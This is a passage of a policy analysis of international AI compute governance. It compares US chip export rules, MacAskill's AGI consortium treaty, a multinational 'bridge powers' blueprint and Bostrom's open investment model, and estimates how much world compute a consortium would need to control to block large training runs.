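Host governments have mostly cooperated so far. According to 虎嗅网's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), Indonesia promised to carry out the rule, Malaysia was considering a law that would make operators disclose who they are and what chips they import, and Singapore sought recognition as a trusted destination. They have good reason to help, because BIS will consider a country's own controls and cooperation when it reviews licences. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and other measures under the rule.

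Washington's commitment to its controls is harder to predict. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). China also has leverage. In late 2025, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, Washington suspended another export rule for a year in return for China suspending its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, nine days before comments on the new rule close, so BIS could still soften the rule as part of a wider deal.

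### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

The US government currently decides for itself who gets chips and on what terms. Belfield proposes making access depend on joining an international regime, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would build on existing export controls.

Under this proposal, a government would first regulate the development of the most capable models at home, for instance by requiring risk assessments and reports from data centres. An international agency would then certify those rules, and a government that later lost its certificate would keep its existing chips but receive no more.

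The November rule already contains some of the measures the Secure Chips Agreement would need, including licences, checks on customers and penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. But American controls are meant to keep advanced computing away from particular countries, while the agreement would reward any country that regulated AI well enough. If China passed inspection, the United States would have to sell it chips or break the agreement. Washington would be giving up a power it now uses against its main rival, which it seems unlikely to do unless China offered something valuable in return.

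Supporters can answer that controls imposed by one government cause resentment. The AI Diffusion Rule also offered better access to those who accepted conditions, and industry and American allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Allies might more readily accept conditions they had helped to write. That would be an advantage over the present system, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each control a stage of production and could weaken controls they disliked.

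Enforcing the agreement against the United States would be harder. No foreign agency could cut the country off from chip designs, because its own companies produce them. Taiwan could refuse to manufacture the chips and the Netherlands could refuse to sell lithography machines, but both rely on American technology and military support. The agreement would therefore restrain importers much more than the largest exporter. It would also depend on every major chip producer taking part, because a state refused by one seller could get better terms from a rival, as in Gheorghe's account of nuclear suppliers.

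### Chinese chips as an alternative

China is the most likely rival seller, and critics of export controls argue that the controls will make it one sooner. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan described China as trying to move nearly every major part of the chip supply chain within its borders in response to American-led controls. American conditions on rocket launches similarly strengthened the case for Ariane.

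So far China produces very little by comparison. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The Institute for Progress puts American production at about 6.9 million B300-equivalents, so Huawei would make between 69,000 and 138,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 170,000 to 345,000 H100-equivalents. That whole year's output would be about enough for one 10²⁷ FLOP run in 100 days.

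Chinese chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a competing chip from Cambricon perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Replacing 289,000 H100s would take about 640,000 to 1.2 million of these Chinese chips. Feith says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

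These figures weaken the objection for the next few years. Cutting off rentals increases demand for Huawei's chips, but manufacturing capacity limits how many Huawei can sell. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which also makes chips for phones and cars. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and causes more defects. Extra orders won't quickly fix these problems, although they do provide money and a political reason to keep working on them.

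The objection is stronger over a decade or more. Huawei would have to multiply its output 50 to 100 times to match US output in 2026. If it doubled its output relative to America's every year, it would catch up in six or seven years. That would be very fast, but Urenco has lasted more than half a century, and a consortium founded on today's chip shortage might outlast the shortage. China could also become a useful supplier to other states well before it caught up, once its own companies had enough chips.

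It is hard to tell how much of this effort the controls caused. Beijing already wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and unlimited access to Nvidia chips would have helped Chinese AI developers but left Huawei with fewer customers. According to Garcia Herrero, Beijing wants to rely less on American chips but needs enough of them to keep up with American models.

### Who can withhold compute

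In late 2026, the US government has more power than any other actor to deny another state compute. It has authority over Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, and its rules extend to chips made in Taiwan. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could each interrupt production, but doing so against US wishes would harm their own interests. Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers also have power because they decide which customers to supply first when supplies are short. But they make money by selling, so they rarely refuse buyers for political reasons unless a government tells them to.

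An AI consortium outside the United States would be subject to the same rules as any other customer. If it gave a Chinese laboratory the computing power of more than about 760 H100s, its suppliers would need a US licence before sending any more chips to the site, even if every member had approved the arrangement. The US government would therefore have a say over whom the consortium could serve, even if it owned no share in it.

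## Two proposed AI consortia and the compute outside them

Two recent proposals would have groups of governments develop advanced AI together, but they treat the compute outside the group differently. The philosopher William MacAskill would forbid members to train very large models without the group's approval, and would cut other countries out of AI trade if they trained such models. The other proposal, by 29 researchers and policy specialists, aims to give middle-sized countries an alternative to buying AI from the United States or China, and it contains no ban.

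### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill set out his plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He describes the note as work in progress and expects to be wrong about many specifics, but he includes a draft treaty, so readers can check how the rules would work together.

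The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive information, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later. Other governments could join by buying equity. Large companies could also buy equity but would get no vote.

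The United States would own 52 per cent of the consortium, and the other eight founders would together own 15 per cent. Later members and investors could buy 23 per cent in stages, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries in "good standing". Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as choosing a company to build the AI, deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes.

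MacAskill's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions, which would let any four of the nine block the United States. His draft treaty omits that condition. Without it, the United States would need fewer than 15 extra percentage points, and perhaps none. If companies bought all 23 per cent on sale and those shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent.

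Members would need the consortium's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to check that they were not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. The consortium could change the threshold as algorithms improved. It would hire one or more existing AI companies to build its own models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt.

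Half the consortium's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full set. MacAskill includes both measures in case the United States tries to take over the project once it has produced AGI.

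Members would receive a share of the profits and could buy chips at least as good as the H100. A country outside the consortium would be in good standing if it stayed below the training threshold and did not attack members. It would receive some of the profits and could pay to use some of the consortium's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose these benefits and any AI-related trade.

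### The ban and the chip supply

Most of the restraint in MacAskill's plan comes from the ban on large training runs and the threat to withhold chips. The founders could enforce both without jointly owning any data centres, since the United States and some of its allies already control exports of chips and the machines that make them. The shared cluster would add profits to distribute and models to sell. It might also get so far ahead that other states would rather buy from the consortium than compete with it.

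The plan punishes forbidden training much more heavily than leaving. A member that left but stayed below the threshold would presumably count as a non-member in good standing. It would lose its vote and its right to buy chips, but keep some of the profits and its access to models. If it then trained a model above the threshold without permission, it would lose those too. This is a sensible use of limited leverage, because a state that leaves without building anything dangerous is not much of a problem.

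Selling chips to members partly undermines this. A member could buy 289,000 H100-equivalents while in good standing, then leave and use them for an unapproved 10²⁷ FLOP run. Refusing to replace the chips would come too late, because one large run takes only a few months. So the consortium would need to limit purchases or have inspectors who could spot such a run early enough to stop it.

The United States would be the hardest member to restrain. Enforcement is a major decision under the draft treaty, so Washington could veto any penalty against itself, much as a government accused of breaking Urenco's rules can. Its allies would have leverage mostly before the treaty was signed. MacAskill suggests they could threaten to withhold lithography machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on it. He accepts that many such threats seem unlikely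 now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the treaty would require so little of the United States. Weak threats may be enough to get the United States to sign, but they are unlikely to secure terms that it would find painful to keep.

China would be difficult for a different reason. It already has enough compute for a 10²⁷ FLOP run and faces American chip controls, so the threat of exclusion would put less added pressure on it than on most countries. The right to buy advanced chips could give China a strong reason to join, if the United States were willing to sell them.

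### A blueprint for "bridge powers"

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for what they call AI bridge powers, countries that have researchers, data and computing sites, but not enough of them to keep up with the leading developers alone. They argue that adopting American or Chinese models would make these countries dependent on a supplier whose government could exploit their data or cut off the service, while avoiding those models could cause their economies and armed forces to fall behind.

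Abecassis and colleagues think freely available models are only a partial answer, because some licences forbid military use and governments may stop companies from releasing the weights of the most capable models. They argue that national champions would duplicate one another's costs and probably still lag. They therefore propose that bridge powers pool their compute, researchers and data in a partnership with a few core sites. The partnership could link data centres in several countries for large training runs. They don't expect it to match American spending soon, but hope that new methods and a focus on reliability will make up some of the difference.

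The Blueprint puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. It counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. The 10²⁷ FLOP run would take a year on 79,000 H100s. But these figures cover only the clusters that Epoch AI had recorded, which held about 1.4 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

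The bridge powers therefore have more compute on their territory than the Blueprint's figures suggest. According to more recent data from Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The other 18 per cent went to other countries, including sites in the Gulf and South-East Asia, and American cloud companies presumably own a good part of it.

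The planned European sites will also open later than Abecassis and colleagues expected. They counted on five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips, but the first is now due in the second half of 2028. The Blueprint projects that by then a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, but the projections may be much too low. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

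Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership could begin by renting compute, but warn against relying on it for long. A foreign provider might fail to protect the partnership's data and algorithms, tamper with its models or cut off its access during a political dispute. They would therefore keep as little of the partnership's work as possible on foreign-owned machines or in countries outside the partnership. They add that better security built into chips might change this assessment by making it harder for a provider to exploit physical access to the machines.

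If the partnership owned its machines, it would not have to rent compute, but it would still depend on chip suppliers. According to the Blueprint's notes, access to compute in practice means access to American-produced chips, and reducing this dependence would require separate investment in a chip industry.

Even so, the partnership could improve its members' bargaining position before it caught up with the leading companies. A customer with a tolerable alternative can often get better terms, as France and West Germany seem to have done at Intelsat while they were still building their Symphonie satellites. If American suppliers know that a European government could use the partnership's models, they have more reason to guarantee their own service.

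The partnership would have much less power to restrain its own members. Abecassis and colleagues propose guaranteeing them cheap access to its models. They also argue that governments with different interests would find it harder than a single state to agree on withholding technology. Both features would make the partnership a more dependable supplier but weaken its ability to enforce rules on members. A departing member could also take its compute with it if members kept ownership of the data centres they contributed.

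### How much compute a consortium would have to cover

Suppose a consortium wants to prevent any outsider from completing a particular training run. Let C be the world's AI compute, s the share of it under the consortium's rules, and T the compute the run needs. The compute outside those rules is then (1 − s)C. Much of it already has users, so let a be the fraction that a single actor could assemble. The consortium can deny that actor the run only if

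$$a(1-s)C < T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > 1-\frac{T}{aC}$$

Total AI compute (C) was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting all the chips sold. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would need 289,000 of them (T). If one actor could assemble a twentieth of the compute outside the consortium, the consortium would have to cover just over 71 per cent of the total to prevent such a run. That would leave about 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside, and a twentieth of those is about 290,000.

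| World compute and need | Coverage required if a = 1 | If a = 0.05 | If a = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C = 20 million, T = 289,000 | 98.6% | 71% | None |
| C doubles to 40 million | 99.3% | 86% | 28% |
| T halves to 144,500 | 99.3% | 86% | 28% |
| C doubles and T halves | 99.6% | 93% | 64% |

Doubling the supply, C, has the same effect as halving the need, T, because only the ratio of T to C matters. When a is 0.01 and C is 20 million, one actor can assemble at most 200,000 H100-equivalents, so the run is already out of reach without a consortium.

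World compute has probably doubled already. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, a rate that would double it in about nine months. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the largest sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, roughly 27 per cent of deployed compute. That implies a total of 44 million, although the 12 million may include sites still under construction. For late 2026, 40 million is therefore a better value for C than 20 million.

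T could halve in several ways. Better algorithms may achieve the same capability with half the operations. A state willing to wait 200 days instead of 100 would need half as many chips. The figure of 289,000 also assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major developers now widely train in 8-bit formats. Chips are usually rated for about twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16. The bottom row of the table may therefore be closest to current conditions.

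These percentages are rough, because most of the estimates behind C could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. With T at 289,000 and a at 0.05, the required coverage at the end of 2025 could be anywhere from 57 to 81 per cent. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller chip makers and does not subtract retired chips, though it thinks retirements make little difference because most of the stock is new.

The value of a is harder to estimate and depends on who is trying to assemble the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using almost 9 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, so 0.05 is a low estimate for a leading developer. Even 0.01 would be a high estimate for a state that had to rent quickly, because the H200 and GB300 clusters on offer in late November 2026 together equal about 100,000 H100s, or 0.25 per cent of a world total of 40 million.

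The value of *a* can also rise as coverage increases. A consortium of every country except China might cover 90 to 95 per cent of the world's compute, but most of the rest would be in China, where the government could try to pool it. With *a* close to 1, the consortium would need to cover nearly 99 per cent. Below that level, it could still deny large runs to small countries and private groups, but probably not to China, the rival its members most worried about.

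Similarly, no consortium could pass the test against the United States. If 72 per cent of the world's compute is on American territory, all other countries together can cover at most 28 per cent. At the end of 2025, the United States would still have had about 14 million H100-equivalents, roughly fifty times what the run needed.

Keeping outsiders from the frontier would take less coverage than denying them a fixed capability. For a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, T is about 1.4 million. With C at 40 million and a at 0.05, the required coverage falls from 86 per cent for a 10²⁷ FLOP run to 28 per cent. But if a 10²⁷ FLOP model is already dangerous, preventing only the larger run will not help much. A fixed threshold also gets harder to enforce each year, as the world's compute grows and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

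### Ownership or rules for other owners

A consortium can cover compute by owning it or by making rules that bind other owners. Ownership would be extremely expensive. Covering 71 per cent of the compute at the end of 2025 would have meant owning about 14 million H100-equivalents. If 100,000 of them cost 4 to 5 billion euros, as the EU expects for a large gigafactory, the total would be about 570 to 710 billion euros, close to the 770 billion dollars the hyperscalers were due to spend in 2026. The consortium would then have to keep buying most of the world's new chips.

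Rules would cost much less. According to Epoch AI, five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so one American law could have achieved about the same coverage. The law might forbid these companies to run unapproved training jobs above 10²⁷ FLOP, for themselves or their customers. Other governments could help write the rule through a consortium, but the US government would enforce it and Congress could repeal it.

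Coverage also depends on whether owners obey the rules and can recognise a forbidden run. A developer might split its work among several owners, or describe training as ordinary customer traffic. If a consortium nominally covered 90 per cent of compute but a tenth of that escaped supervision, effective coverage would be 81 per cent. On the late-2026 figure of 40 million, that coverage would not stop an actor who could assemble a twentieth of the remaining 19 per cent.

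MacAskill's plan relies mostly on rules. The United States and the other founders would cover at least 72 per cent of the world's compute if their companies obeyed the ban. They would need to cover most of the compute outside the United States and China to reach 86 per cent. His offer to countries in good standing makes sense because a country that accepts the threshold adds its compute to the total covered without joining. The Blueprint covers only the sites its members choose to contribute and does not limit what they do with other compute.

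### Restraint without scarcity

MacAskill wants the consortium to get far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. He does not think this requires making outside training runs impossible, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. If rivals' training compute grows fivefold a year, they would need about eight months to match a run three times as large as theirs, and about 17 months to match one ten times as large. Better algorithms or stolen model weights could shorten both periods.

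A threefold lead looks feasible for a consortium that includes the United States. If the largest private run used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the consortium would need about 4.3 million H100s for 100 days, or 11 per cent of a world total of 40 million. A tenfold lead would take over 14 million, more than a third of the total, and the companies already using those chips would presumably object. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that any currently feasible joint project would be large enough to gain a commanding lead.

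Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why even a short lead might matter. If AGI could quickly improve itself until it was far more capable than any person, the first project to build it might gain enough power to become, in effect, a world government. Forethought therefore argues that several governments should share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The argument depends on AI improving very quickly and for long enough, with the gains concentrated in one project, which Forethought considers possible but uncertain. If progress spreads to competitors within weeks, the consortium would have little time to use its lead.

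Benefits might also keep states with other sources of compute within the rules, depending on how much a state would lose by breaking them. Suppose 190 countries were in good standing under MacAskill's treaty and shared its 10 per cent of the equity, half equally and half by population. A country with 1 per cent of their population would receive about 0.08 per cent of the profits, or 760 million dollars for every trillion. If profits were enormous, that would matter a great deal to many governments, but it would hardly persuade a large state to give up its own frontier models. Access to the consortium's best models might be more persuasive, because a state could not buy an equivalent elsewhere while the consortium kept its lead.

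The best case for joint ownership is that it could restrain how members use the shared cluster. Bostrom describes one form of kill switch that no country could trigger alone. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine key-holders and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines. In MacAskill's plan, dividing the model's weights among the founders would also make it harder for one government to copy the model and leave.

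Such vetoes would not require the consortium to control any outside compute. If six founders thought a model was too dangerous to deploy, they could stop the consortium from running it even while chips were cheap and plentiful elsewhere. The Dutch used a veto similarly at Urenco to make Brazil accept conditions on its plutonium. But a government that lost such a vote could try to train a similar model on other machines. A veto is therefore most useful when the shared model is well ahead of any outside model and would take long enough to copy that the other members could respond.

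The United States might also be able to defeat the technical vetoes, because half the data centres would be on its territory and its engineers might find a way to bypass the kill switches. Putting the other half abroad would limit what it could seize, but it could also use the much larger amount of compute that American companies own. Kill switches would probably restrain the United States better during an ordinary disagreement than after it had decided to break the treaty.

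MacAskill has his own doubts about joint control. It could be slow and bureaucratic, and involving more governments would give spies more opportunities. An international project might concentrate too much power compared with regulated private companies. Bostrom raises similar problems of speed and espionage in discussing a "CERN for AGI". These problems apply to the Blueprint too, because it would bring together researchers from many countries. Abecassis and colleagues recommend quick decisions and independent management, but a partnership might need many more security checks than they describe.

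### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom proposes open global investment as an alternative to an intergovernmental consortium. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force out foreign shareholders. Bostrom regards the present AI industry as an incomplete version of this model. He does not hold the proposal with great conviction and offers it as an option to compare with others.

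Voting rights could be separate from rights to profits. In one illustration, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but a company might offer the other two only to citizens of countries that agreed to rules for responsible AI. This would give governments a small incentive to accept the rules, even without a jointly owned cluster. The incentive would be weaker than the threat of losing chips, because a country that refused could still buy class A shares and build its own AI.

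Bostrom argues that the model is also fairer than an American government project. He estimates the Gini coefficient for ownership of the world's shares at 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means complete equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. A project in which all Americans had equal stakes and everyone else had none would score about 0.96. The comparison leaves out how much each group would trust the project, and open investment could also make the founders of AI companies extraordinarily rich.

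Private investment would be quicker to arrange than a treaty and need less public money. Bostrom writes that an "Intelsat for AGI" would not by itself stop competing projects, and that many governments might struggle to pay for their share. He wrote this before MacAskill published the 2026 treaty draft, which addresses competition by banning unapproved runs. Bostrom would probably reply that states could add a similar ban to his model, because the United States could license AI companies and use its influence over chip supplies whoever owned the shares.

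Foreign shareholders would still depend on the host government. Iran received no uranium from its stake in Eurodif, and after 2007 France did not let it collect its dividends. Bostrom hopes that treaties, data centres in several countries and shared kill switches would make expropriation harder, and that wealthy investors in the host country would oppose it. He also accepts that the United States might restrict sales of its most capable AI on security grounds, and that rivals such as China might keep developing their own even if they held American shares.

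Bostrom concedes that China could be more willing to close its own projects in favour of a joint intergovernmental one than in favour of an American company, even if it could invest in that company on equal terms. But he thinks it very unlikely that the United States, China and the other leading countries would all give up their own projects for a single international one.
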